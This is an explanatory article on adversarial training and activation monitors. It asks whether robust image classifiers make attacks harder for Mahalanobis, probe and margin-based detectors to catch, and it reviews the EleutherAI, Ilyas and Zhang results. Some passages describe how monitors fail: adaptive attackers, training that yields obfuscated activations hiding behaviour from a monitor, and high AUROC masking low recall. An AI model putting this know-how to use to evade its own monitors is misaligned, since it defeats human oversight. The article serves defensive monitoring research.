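# Does adversarial robustness hide attacks from activation monitors?

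## Adversarial training, activation monitors and how detection is measured

An activation monitor reads the numbers a neural network computes in its inner layers and flags inputs that look like attacks or harmful requests. Such monitors add little computation because the network already computes those numbers to answer. Google DeepMind uses them on its language model, Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built them.

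Adversarial training, an older defence than activation monitoring, hardens the network itself so that fewer attacks succeed. It would be natural to use both, but adversarial training also changes the network's activations, and the attacks that still succeed might no longer produce unusual ones. Researchers have reported evidence for and against this.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

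An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version. Take a natural input $x$, a measure of distance $D$ and a small number $\epsilon$, the budget. A changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and

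$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon.$$

The budget is needed because, without it, an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. For images, the most common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255, the usual one for the benchmark CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't follow this rule, but defend it because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

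Text has no equally simple limit on how much an attacker can change the input. For language models, the closest equivalent to an adversarial example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

Ordinary training picks the model's parameters so as to minimize its average loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

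$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y$ for the correct label of $x$, $L$ for the loss, $\delta$ for the attacker's change, $S$ for the set of changes that the budget allows and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change in $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, training alternates between the two. It attacks a batch of images by taking repeated small steps that raise the loss, pulling each image back inside the budget after every step, and then updates the parameters on the attacked images.

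The search for the worst change is only approximate, so the robustness gained from adversarial training depends on how good the search is. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that much worse changes are hard to find with this kind of search.

A model trained this way is called robust, though attacks still fool it fairly often. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 robust models from a public leaderboard. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unchanged images correctly and 75.28% under attack. An attack therefore turns a right answer into a wrong one for about 18 images in every 100, and a monitor would have to catch those cases. On that benchmark,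 the robust models' accuracy on unchanged images is also on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

### Activations and the monitors that read them

Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and these lists are called activations. A language model produces one list per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). Each list, written $h$, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, often several thousand in total.

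A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to recognize a labelled property, such as harmfulness. The simplest kind is linear. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ at some chosen layer, its score is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} h_j,$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each dimension. Training sets the weights so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This is very little arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes, which are somewhat more elaborate, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a language model check the same prompts. The weak point of a probe is its dependence on labelled examples, and the same researchers found that accuracy drops on kinds of input that the training data lacked.

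An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. Its builder fits it to normal activations only, and it flags whatever lies far from them. The standard measure of "far" is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h)^2 = (h-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu).$$

The symbol $\mu$ is the mean of the normal activations, so $h-\mu$ gives the direction and size of the new input's departure from that mean. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much normal activations vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$, rescales the departure by that variation. (The sign $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product comes out as a single number.)

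Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A departure of 5 from the mean adds $(5/10)^2 = 0.25$ to the squared distance along the first direction, but $(5/1)^2 = 25$ along the second. An attack that changes the activations only slightly can therefore stand out if the change is in a direction where normal activations vary little.

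Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this measure to image classifiers. They computed a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scored each image by its distance to the nearest class. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal CIFAR-10 images, their detector caught 95.8% of the adversarial examples from one well-known strong attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. Detection has been less reliable in language models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer by a faulty rule whenever certain names appeared in the prompt, then tried to detect those answers as anomalies. Detection was excellent on some tasks and close to chance on others.

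Some detectors first translate the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a very large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, but the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of the entries in $z$ to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ until the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. Researchers hope that each entry of $z$ stands for one recognizable concept. Single dimensions of $h$ usually do not, because networks store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used a dictionary of about half a million features, of which 64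 were active at a time.

A monitor can use $z$ in either of the ways already described. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on it. Johnston and colleagues computed an anomaly score from it by counting the features that a new input activates but no trusted input did. It is unclear how much using $z$ instead of raw activations helps. Tillman and Mossing's feature-based probes beat probes on raw activations when they took each feature's highest value across the passage, but they also cite earlier comparisons that found little or no gain. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a test of detectors for malicious prompts, warns that features with interpretable-looking names can still reflect quirks of a particular dataset.

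### Three meanings of "robust"

"Robust" can describe the model, the monitor, or a method of training the two together, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

A robust model tends to give the right answer under attack, but some attacks still succeed. For monitoring, the important question is whether those attacks produce activations that look normal.

A robust monitor keeps working when the attacker tries to fool both it and the model. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines this by treating the model and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every $x'$ within the budget, either gives the correct label or rejects. Requiring a correct label on $x$ rules out a detector that rejects everything. Under this definition, a monitor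 fails on $x$ if any $x'$ within the budget both fools the model and passes the detector.

Training can also use the monitor's score, for instance by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The model can then reduce the penalty by dropping the unwanted behaviour, or by keeping the behaviour and changing its activations so that the monitor no longer detects it. Researchers call the latter obfuscated activations. The question here is which of the two outcomes training produces.

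The training objective of Mądry and colleagues has no term for a monitor, so it doesn't reward hiding attacks from one. If adversarial training does hide attacks, it does so as a side effect.

### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attacker targets only the model, and the experimenter then checks how many of the resulting inputs the monitor flags. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that both fool the model and evade the monitor.

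Carlini and colleagues think static tests provide very little evidence that a defence works. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, under which defenders should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, except perhaps for a replaceable secret such as a key. Google took the same position in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), arguing that static attacks give a baseline but a resourceful attacker will tailor the attack to the defence.

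Static tests, in which the attacker doesn't try to evade the monitor, can help explain why detection drops. If a monitor does worse on a robust model than on an ordinary one in these tests, the cause must be the robust model or the kind of attack that still works on it. Static tests cannot show that the monitor would still work against an attacker who did try to evade it.

### AUROC and recall at 1% false positives

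A monitor gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. Recall is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

The most common summary avoids choosing a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor scores a random attack above a random normal input, with ties counting half:

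$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-}),$$

where $S^{+}$ is the score of the attack and $S^{-}$ that of the normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is handy for comparing detectors, but it can flatter them. Imagine a monitor that scores 5% of normal inputs above every attack and the other 95% below every attack. Its AUROC is 0.95. Yet any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of normal inputs sits above all the attacks and catches none.

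A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many unsafe cases when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for language-model agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Another had an AUROC of 0.957 on a different benchmark and caught 64% of unsafe cases with the same false-alarm target.

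For this reason, many papers also report recall at 1% false positives, the share of attacks caught when the threshold flags 1% of normal inputs. This recall is often low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at that rate, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%.

Even a much better monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Take 10,000 normal inputs and 100 attacks, and a threshold that flags 100 of the normal inputs and 90 of the attacks:

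| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 190 | 9,910 | 10,100 |

A monitor that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate is excellent by the standards of the field. But if it checks 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless inputs, only 90 of its 190 alarms (47%) are real. With 10 attacks instead of 100, only 9 of 109 alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues allowed for this when they set their thresholds, by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that ten independent checks on one harmless task, each with a 5% false positive rate, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

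### The three views

Researchers' findings on robust training and monitoring support three different answers:

- Robust training hides attacks, because a robust model relies less on non-robust features (predictive patterns that small changes can destroy), so an attack that still succeeds has to make the activations resemble those of a genuine input from another class; a small experiment by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points this way.
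- Robust training helps detection, because it widens the margin (the lead of the top class's score over the runner-up's) on normal inputs while successful attacks stay close to the boundary between classes, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, argue.
- The attacker's knowledge decides, because a monitor that catches static attacks on any model, robust or not, may still fail once somebody aims at the monitor itself.

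## The view that robust training hides attacks

The main evidence that robust training hides attacks from activation monitors is a small EleutherAI experiment on image classifiers. An older theory about why adversarial examples exist would predict the same result, although its developers were not thinking about monitors.

### EleutherAI's image experiment

EleutherAI was mainly studying anomaly detection in language models, with mixed results, and tried the same detectors on images as a side experiment. Its post is undated, but it mentions the language model Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, and it came out before the April 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues from the same project.

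The team compared an ordinary image classifier with one robust model, Carmon2019Unlabeled. The detector scored each image by the Mahalanobis distance between its activations at a given layer and those of trusted images. It separated adversarial images from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, on the ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance on the robust one.

The team also tried a detector based on attribution patching, which estimates how much each internal part of a network affects the output. The direct way to measure this is to replace a part's activation $h$ with some neutral value $\bar{h}$, run the network again and see how far the output $F$ moves. That takes a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates the effects from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each activation:

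$$\Delta F \approx (\bar{h} - h)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}.$$

EleutherAI set the neutral value by taking the original activation and resetting it to average along the few directions in which activations vary most. The detector then flagged unusual effects instead of unusual activations. Its accuracy depended heavily on the layer for the ordinary classifier, and was slightly better than chance at most layers for the robust one. This might mean some trace of the attack survives in how the robust model uses its activations, but the signal was very weak.

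This is thin evidence for a general claim. EleutherAI tested one robust model and called the experiment exploratory. Its simple detector used a single mean for all normal activations, whereas Lee and colleagues had computed one for each class. EleutherAI's short summary of the project, *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, called adversarial images relatively easy to detect but added that the team had not tested attacks on the detectors themselves. A follow-up post, *mad research update 2*, covered only language models, and the team then gave anomaly detection a lower priority.

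EleutherAI also did not report the attack, its budget, the dataset, or whether it scored only successful attacks. The last omission could change what the result means, because a robust model resists many attacks and a failed attack may barely change the activations. If a quarter of the attacked images fooled the robust model, and the detector ranked those as well as it did on the ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on the rest, the AUROC over all attacked images would be $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.575$. In a small experiment, that could be mistaken for chance. Robust training would then have stopped most of the attacks without making the successful ones harder to detect.

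### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that do predict the class but that small changes to the input can reverse. Johnston and colleagues cite this as an example of a model responding to regularities its supervisors don't know about, which anomaly detection is meant to catch.

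The formal definitions are for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if a correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

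$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $S$ is again the set of changes the budget allows, and "inf" denotes the worst case over those changes. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

A classifier in this framework adds up its features with learned weights and takes the sign of the total. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because both reduce the loss. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust features, because an attacker can change the input so that they indicate the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations in a deep network's penultimate layer, the last one before the output, as its features. A claim about which features a model uses is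 therefore also a claim about what a monitor at that layer can read.

To show that real images contain both kinds of feature, the researchers built two training sets from CIFAR-10. The first was meant to contain only robust features. For each training image $x$, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and changed it step by step until a robust model's penultimate-layer activations nearly matched those for $x$. They gave the result the label of $x$. The rest of the picture came from the random starting image, so it had no connection with the label. As a control, they made another set in the same way with an ordinary model.

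They then trained new classifiers on these sets without adversarial training and tested them on the original test images. The budgets below limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so they are not comparable with the 8/255 mentioned earlier.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy, budget 0.25 | Accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
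| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Made with the robust model | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Made with the ordinary model | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The classifier trained on robust-only images kept 48% accuracy under attacks that reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 4%. It was trained without attacks, so its robustness must have come from the data. It is far less robust than the adversarially trained model, partly because the method for constructing the images is only approximate.

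The control images still looked mostly like the random images they started from, even though their penultimate activations in the ordinary model were close to those of a quite different picture. An attacker can therefore copy normal activations in an ordinary classifier without changing the picture much, but doing so in a robust model requires a visible change. So if robust training does make attacks harder to detect, that applies to static attackers, who don't try to copy normal activations.

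The researchers designed the second training set so that only non-robust features would predict the label. They picked a target class for each image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. Classifiers trained on such sets nevertheless reached 63.3% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they reached 87.9%.

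Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the random version might let a little information from robust features through, so they also tried a fixed rule that relabeled every image of one class as one particular other class. Robust features can then only lower accuracy on normal images, because they point to the wrong answer. The classifiers still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet selection.

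These results suggest that in an adversarial example against an ordinary classifier, the non-robust features match the target class while the robust features still match the original one. Natural images seldom combine features in this way, so the activations should look unusual. A robust model makes little use of non-robust features, so an attacker has to change the robust features to fool it. The activations then move towards those of a genuine image of the wrong class.

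Ilyas and colleagues also proved a theorem that bears on the Mahalanobis distance in particular. They considered two bell-shaped classes with opposite means and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$. The classifier learns a mean and a covariance, and together these define a Mahalanobis distance that describes how strongly the classifier responds to a change in each direction. Ordinary training recovers $\Sigma_*$. Adversarial training with a small budget recovers the same mean, but it replaces the covariance with

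$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a number that shrinks as the budget grows. With no budget at all, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula gives back $\Sigma_*$.

The change is proportionally largest in the directions where the data vary least. The two uncorrelated directions in the earlier example have standard deviations of 10 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ for illustration, the variance of 100 becomes 102, while the variance of 1 becomes 2.6. A deviation of 5 in the narrow direction then adds 9.5 to the squared distance instead of 25. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier less responsive in the directions where a Mahalanobis detector is most sensitive to small changes. The theorem does not prove that detection gets worse, though, because it concerns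 the classifier's own distance between inputs, and a monitor fits a separate distance to activations.

### A worked example with two classes

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a setting simple enough that one can calculate the effect of robust training. Each input has one strong feature, $x_1$, which equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and is the opposite of the label otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from the paper, let $p = 0.95$, $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.2$.

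A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of the weak features, $m$, has a mean of $0.2y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.1. The sign of $m$ gives the right label 97.7% of the time, which is better than $x_1$ alone. The best possible classifier combines $x_1$ and $m$ and is right 99.2% of the time.

Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.4 towards the wrong class. This shift is small compared with the features' variation, but it moves the mean of $m$ from $0.2y$ to $-0.2y$. The accuracy of $m$ alone falls from 97.7% to 2.3%, and that of the combined classifier from 99.2% to 9.8%. Ilyas and colleagues would call the weak features useful but non-robust, because the shift makes their correlation with the label negative. The strong feature is robust, because its correlation with the label would fall only from 0.9 to 0.5 if the attacker shifted it by 0.4 too.

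Suppose that a monitor reads $x_1$ and $m$ as activations. Within the class $+1$, $x_1$ has mean 0.9 and variance 0.19, $m$ has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance to that class is

$$d_{+}^2 = \frac{(x_1 - 0.9)^2}{0.19} + \frac{(m - 0.2)^2}{0.01}.$$

The distance to the class $-1$ has plus signs in place of the minus signs. For typical inputs whose true label is $+1$, the results are:

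| Input | $x_1$ | $m$ | Squared distance to class $+1$ | Squared distance to class $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $+1$ | $+0.2$ | 0.05 | 35 |
| Normal, with a misleading $x_1$ | $-1$ | $+0.2$ | 19 | 16 |
| Weak features shifted by the attacker | $+1$ | $-0.2$ | 16 | 19 |

The attacked input lies far from both classes because $x_1$ still matches the original class and is inconsistent with the rest of the input. Its squared distance to the nearer class is about 16. For two Gaussian measurements, 99% of ordinary inputs would have a squared distance below 9.2, so a monitor with that cut-off flags the attacked input.

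The monitor still makes errors here, partly because one normal input in 20 has a misleading $x_1$ and so shows the same contradiction without any attack. Allowing for random variation in $m$, the cut-off of 9.2 flags about 79% of attacked inputs and 4.4% of normal ones, and the AUROC is about 0.95. The result also depends on the monitor reading the pooled value $m$. If it read $x_1$ and the 100 weak features separately, a normal input would have a squared distance of about 101 on average, and the 99% cut-off would be about 137. The attack would add only 16 to the squared distance, so the monitor would usually miss it.

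A robust model in this setting has to give up the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on normal inputs has an accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when an attacker can shift every feature by $2\eta$ or more. (Here $\delta$ is an error rate, not a change to the input.) With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right on 99% of normal inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones. They also proved that adversarial training of a certain linear classifier, with weak features at least twice as strong as those here, gives one that is right with probability $p$ both with and without an attack, as long as the attacker can shift each feature by less than 1. Using only $x_1$ achieves this.

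A model that keeps only $x_1$ is therefore right 95% of the time, and the shift of 0.4 in the weak features does not affect it. To fool it on an input where $x_1$ is right, the attacker has to change $x_1$. If the attacker moves $x_1$ from $+1$ to $-1$, the squared distance to the class $-1$ is 0.05, the same as for a genuine member of that class. A monitor that reads only $x_1$ cannot distinguish the two, so its AUROC on such attacks is 0.5. This attack changes $x_1$ by 2, five times the earlier shift of 0.4.

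### What would have to be true of real networks

The example predicts hidden attacks only if the robust model's activations no longer contain the weak features. Suppose the model ignored them in its answer but still computed $m$ in its inner layers. An attacker who changed only $x_1$ would leave $m$ as it was, and a monitor that read both $x_1$ and $m$ would detect the same contradiction as before, with a squared distance of 16. The view therefore depends partly on robust networks discarding non-robust features, rather than just not using them for the answer.

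The attack also has to move the input far enough to look normal to the monitor. Moving $x_1$ from $+1$ to $-0.1$ changes the answer but leaves a squared distance of 3.4 to the class $-1$. Every normal input in this model scores 0.05, so a monitor with a threshold based on normal data would catch every such attack. *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (2018), which compares classifiers with the way living cells recognize molecules, suggests that real attacks on robust models may look like this. It proposes that the most effective changes combine meaningful features and produce ambiguous patterns at the boundary between classes. Such patterns may be uncommon in normal data, in which case a monitor could detect them.

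However, Tsipras and colleagues found that the features of robust image classifiers give clean interpolations between classes, similar to those from generative models, so large changes guided by these features can produce plausible members of the other class. How far an attack goes depends on its budget and on whether the attacker stops as soon as the answer changes, neither of which EleutherAI reported.

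Some detectors do not read activations, and they might detect attacks that an activation monitor misses. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes one that makes many small changes to a model's parameters and records how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the new input in the normal way, its loss should rise and fall together with the loss on at least some trusted inputs, so the method treats a weak correlation as a warning. The method did well at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that somebody has trained into a model, and the paper reports preliminary evidence that it also detects adversarial images.

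This may not help with a robust model. If a successful attack works through the same features as a genuine image of the wrong class, the model would process both in much the same way, and the attack could correlate strongly with trusted images of that class. The method is more likely to work if the attack still relies on some unusual part of the model's processing. The slightly better-than-chance result with attribution patching might suggest that it does.

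### The objection that the features are entangled

The argument so far treats robust and non-robust features as separate, which critics of Ilyas and colleagues have questioned. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that under the formal definition, a useful non-robust feature can be a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. The mixture predicts the class because of its robust part, and an attacker can reverse it by changing its useless part.

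Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this but reply that their experiments rule it out as the full explanation. If attacks changed only the useless part of such mixtures, a classifier trained on the mislabelled images would have learned patterns that predict nothing in normal images, and it would not have reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set. They also concede that not all adversarial examples need to exploit useful features, and cite attacks constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that do not. This leaves a gap in the argument for hidden attacks, because a robust model might still be vulnerable to attacks of this kind, which would not necessarily resemble genuine images.

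Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) raised a more practical objection in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features respond to. For example, the texture of a dog's nose is easy to alter, but it is part of the larger pattern of a dog, which is harder to alter. If so, an attack on an ordinary classifier might disturb both kinds of feature, and robust training could not remove one kind without affecting the other.

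To test this, they combined the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a classifier on mislabelled attacked images with random target classes, so that it should learn only non-robust features, and tested it on images in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the classifier would do no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 21–23% on test sets made with robust models of various strengths. When a fixed rule set the target classes instead, any robust features the classifier had learned should have pushed it below chance, but it scored 11–14%. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the corresponding ranges were 24–31% and 22–24%. The classifier beat chance in every case, so the two kinds of features overlap.

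The overlap seems to be only partial, however. The classifier with random target classes scored 46.8% on normal CIFAR-10 images, but it lost about two-thirds of its lead over guessing on images that kept only robust features. Some of that loss must come from how the researchers made those images, since an ordinary classifier also fell from 94% to between 56% and 80% on them. Still, the non-robust features appear to include much that the robust features do not.

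Entanglement also doesn't remove the contradiction that a monitor could detect. If an attack gives a dog's nose the texture of a cat's but leaves the rest of the dog unchanged, the nose doesn't match the rest of the image. The mismatch may be less sharp than in the worked example, where the weak features are independent of $x_1$ once the class is fixed. But a monitor needs only a combination of activations that is rare among normal images.

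Entanglement causes more problems for the claim about robust models, because robustness is a matter of degree. A feature that survives small changes to the input may not survive larger ones. Springer and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model trained at a perturbation budget of 1/2 and tested it on images that kept only the features of a less robust model. It scored 18.2% when the less robust model had been trained at a budget of 1/16, and 70.5% when that budget was 1/4. On the ImageNet selection, the two scores were much closer, at 46.1% and 49.0%. At least on CIFAR-10, stronger adversarial training seems to drop features gradually, starting with the most fragile.

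An attack that still succeeds may therefore work through the least robust of the remaining features and leave the most robust ones mostly unchanged. That would produce the same contradiction found in ordinary classifiers, but a smaller one. If so, a static attack should be harder to detect on a robust model than on an ordinary one, but there is no general reason for detection to fall to chance, as it did in EleutherAI's experiment.

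## The view that robust training helps detection

An attack on a robust model may have to work through the same features as a genuine image of the wrong class, but it usually cannot move the input far into that class. A robust model's scores change slowly as the input changes, so an attacker limited to small changes may only just cross the boundary between the two classes. Such an input is easy to push back across the boundary, and a detector can test for that.

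### The margin argument

Zhang and colleagues worked out how far past the boundary an attack can get. If a change of length $\epsilon$ in the input moves the model's list of class scores, $f(x)$, by at most $L\epsilon$, with both lengths Euclidean, then $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the model (earlier formulas used $L$ for the loss). The margin, $q(x)$, is the top class score minus the second-highest.

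Say the model puts the natural image $x$ in class $a$ and the attacked image $x'$ in class $b$. At $x$, class $a$ leads $b$ by at least $q(x)$. At $x'$, class $b$ leads $a$ by at least $q(x')$. The attack must therefore have shifted the difference between these two scores by at least $q(x) + q(x')$. The largest shift the budget allows is $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$, which happens when one score rises and the other falls by the same amount. So

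$$q(x) + q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \epsilon.$$

The defender sees $x'$ but not $x$. But a margin is never negative, so $q(x')$ alone cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$. A detector that refuses every input whose margin is at or below this bound catches every successful attack within the budget, however the attacker found it.

With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.71. A photograph that scores 3.0 for "cat" and 2.7 for "dog" has a margin of 0.3. An attacker can make "dog" win, but by no more than 0.41, so the detector refuses the result. If the margin had been 1.2, no attack within the budget could have changed the answer, because "cat" would still lead by at least 0.49. The detector also refuses unattacked images with small margins, such as one with a margin of 0.5.

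For most networks, nobody knows a useful value of $L$. The bounds that one can prove are so large that the threshold would exceed nearly every margin. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate $L$ separately for each input, by attacking the input themselves. Their simpler detector takes an input $u$ and makes up to ten small steps that try to change the model's answer, without leaving the budget. Call the result $u'$, and let $q(u')$ be the lead that the original answer still has there, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The estimate is

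$$L' = \frac{q(u) - q(u')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon},$$

and the detector raises an alarm if $q(u) + q(u') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\epsilon$. Putting the first formula into the second leaves only $q(u') \le 0$. In other words, the alarm goes off exactly when the defender's own attack changes the model's answer.

If an attacker changed the model's answer by moving $x$ to $x'$ within the budget, then moving $x'$ back to $x$ is also within the budget and changes the answer again. A good enough search starting from $x'$ will find that change or another one that leads to a different class, which sets off the alarm. An unattacked input sets off the alarm only if a change within the budget can alter the model's answer to it.

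A refined version of the detector also moves from $u$ to a nearby point where the model's margin is larger, and uses the distance to that point. For the same trial attack, it flags everything the simpler version flags and sometimes slightly more.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training keeps the loss low at the worst point within the budget, so it moves the boundary away from normal images. Fewer normal images then lie within reach of a boundary, so the detector refuses fewer of them. *MMA Training* (2018) observes that many other defences are also related to increasing the distance between normal images and the boundary, although their designers often don't describe them that way.

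Zhang and colleagues describe this as widening the margins of normal inputs, but the margins widen only relative to how fast the scores change. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinary models of the same designs. The robust ones were generally less confident even on normal images, which usually means a smaller lead for the top class. But if $L$ falls by a larger factor than the margin $q(x)$ does, the ratio $q(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$ still rises, and no attack smaller than this ratio can change the answer.

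Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on VGG16, a standard image classifier, with CIFAR-10. They trained one copy normally and one adversarially, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 (the same measure as in the table from Ilyas and colleagues). The refined detector gave these results:

| Detector's budget | False positives, ordinary model | False positives, robust model | Attacks caught, robust model |
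|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 4.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 20.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 32.2% | 99.6% |

"Attacks caught" counts only attacks that fooled the model. On the ordinary model, the detector caught all of them at every budget, but at a budget of 0.5 it did so by rejecting nearly every input. Adversarial training cut false positives by about two-thirds or more in every row, and the detector still caught at least 99% of successful attacks. The simpler detector's rate fell further, to between 92.0% and 98.4% on the robust model. Training on images with added random noise, a milder way to make a model robust, reduced false positives at a budget of 0.5 to 51.5%.

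### Certified and observed detection

The 99.6% in the table is the rate observed on the attacks the researchers tried. A certified detector comes with a proof that it catches every successful attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

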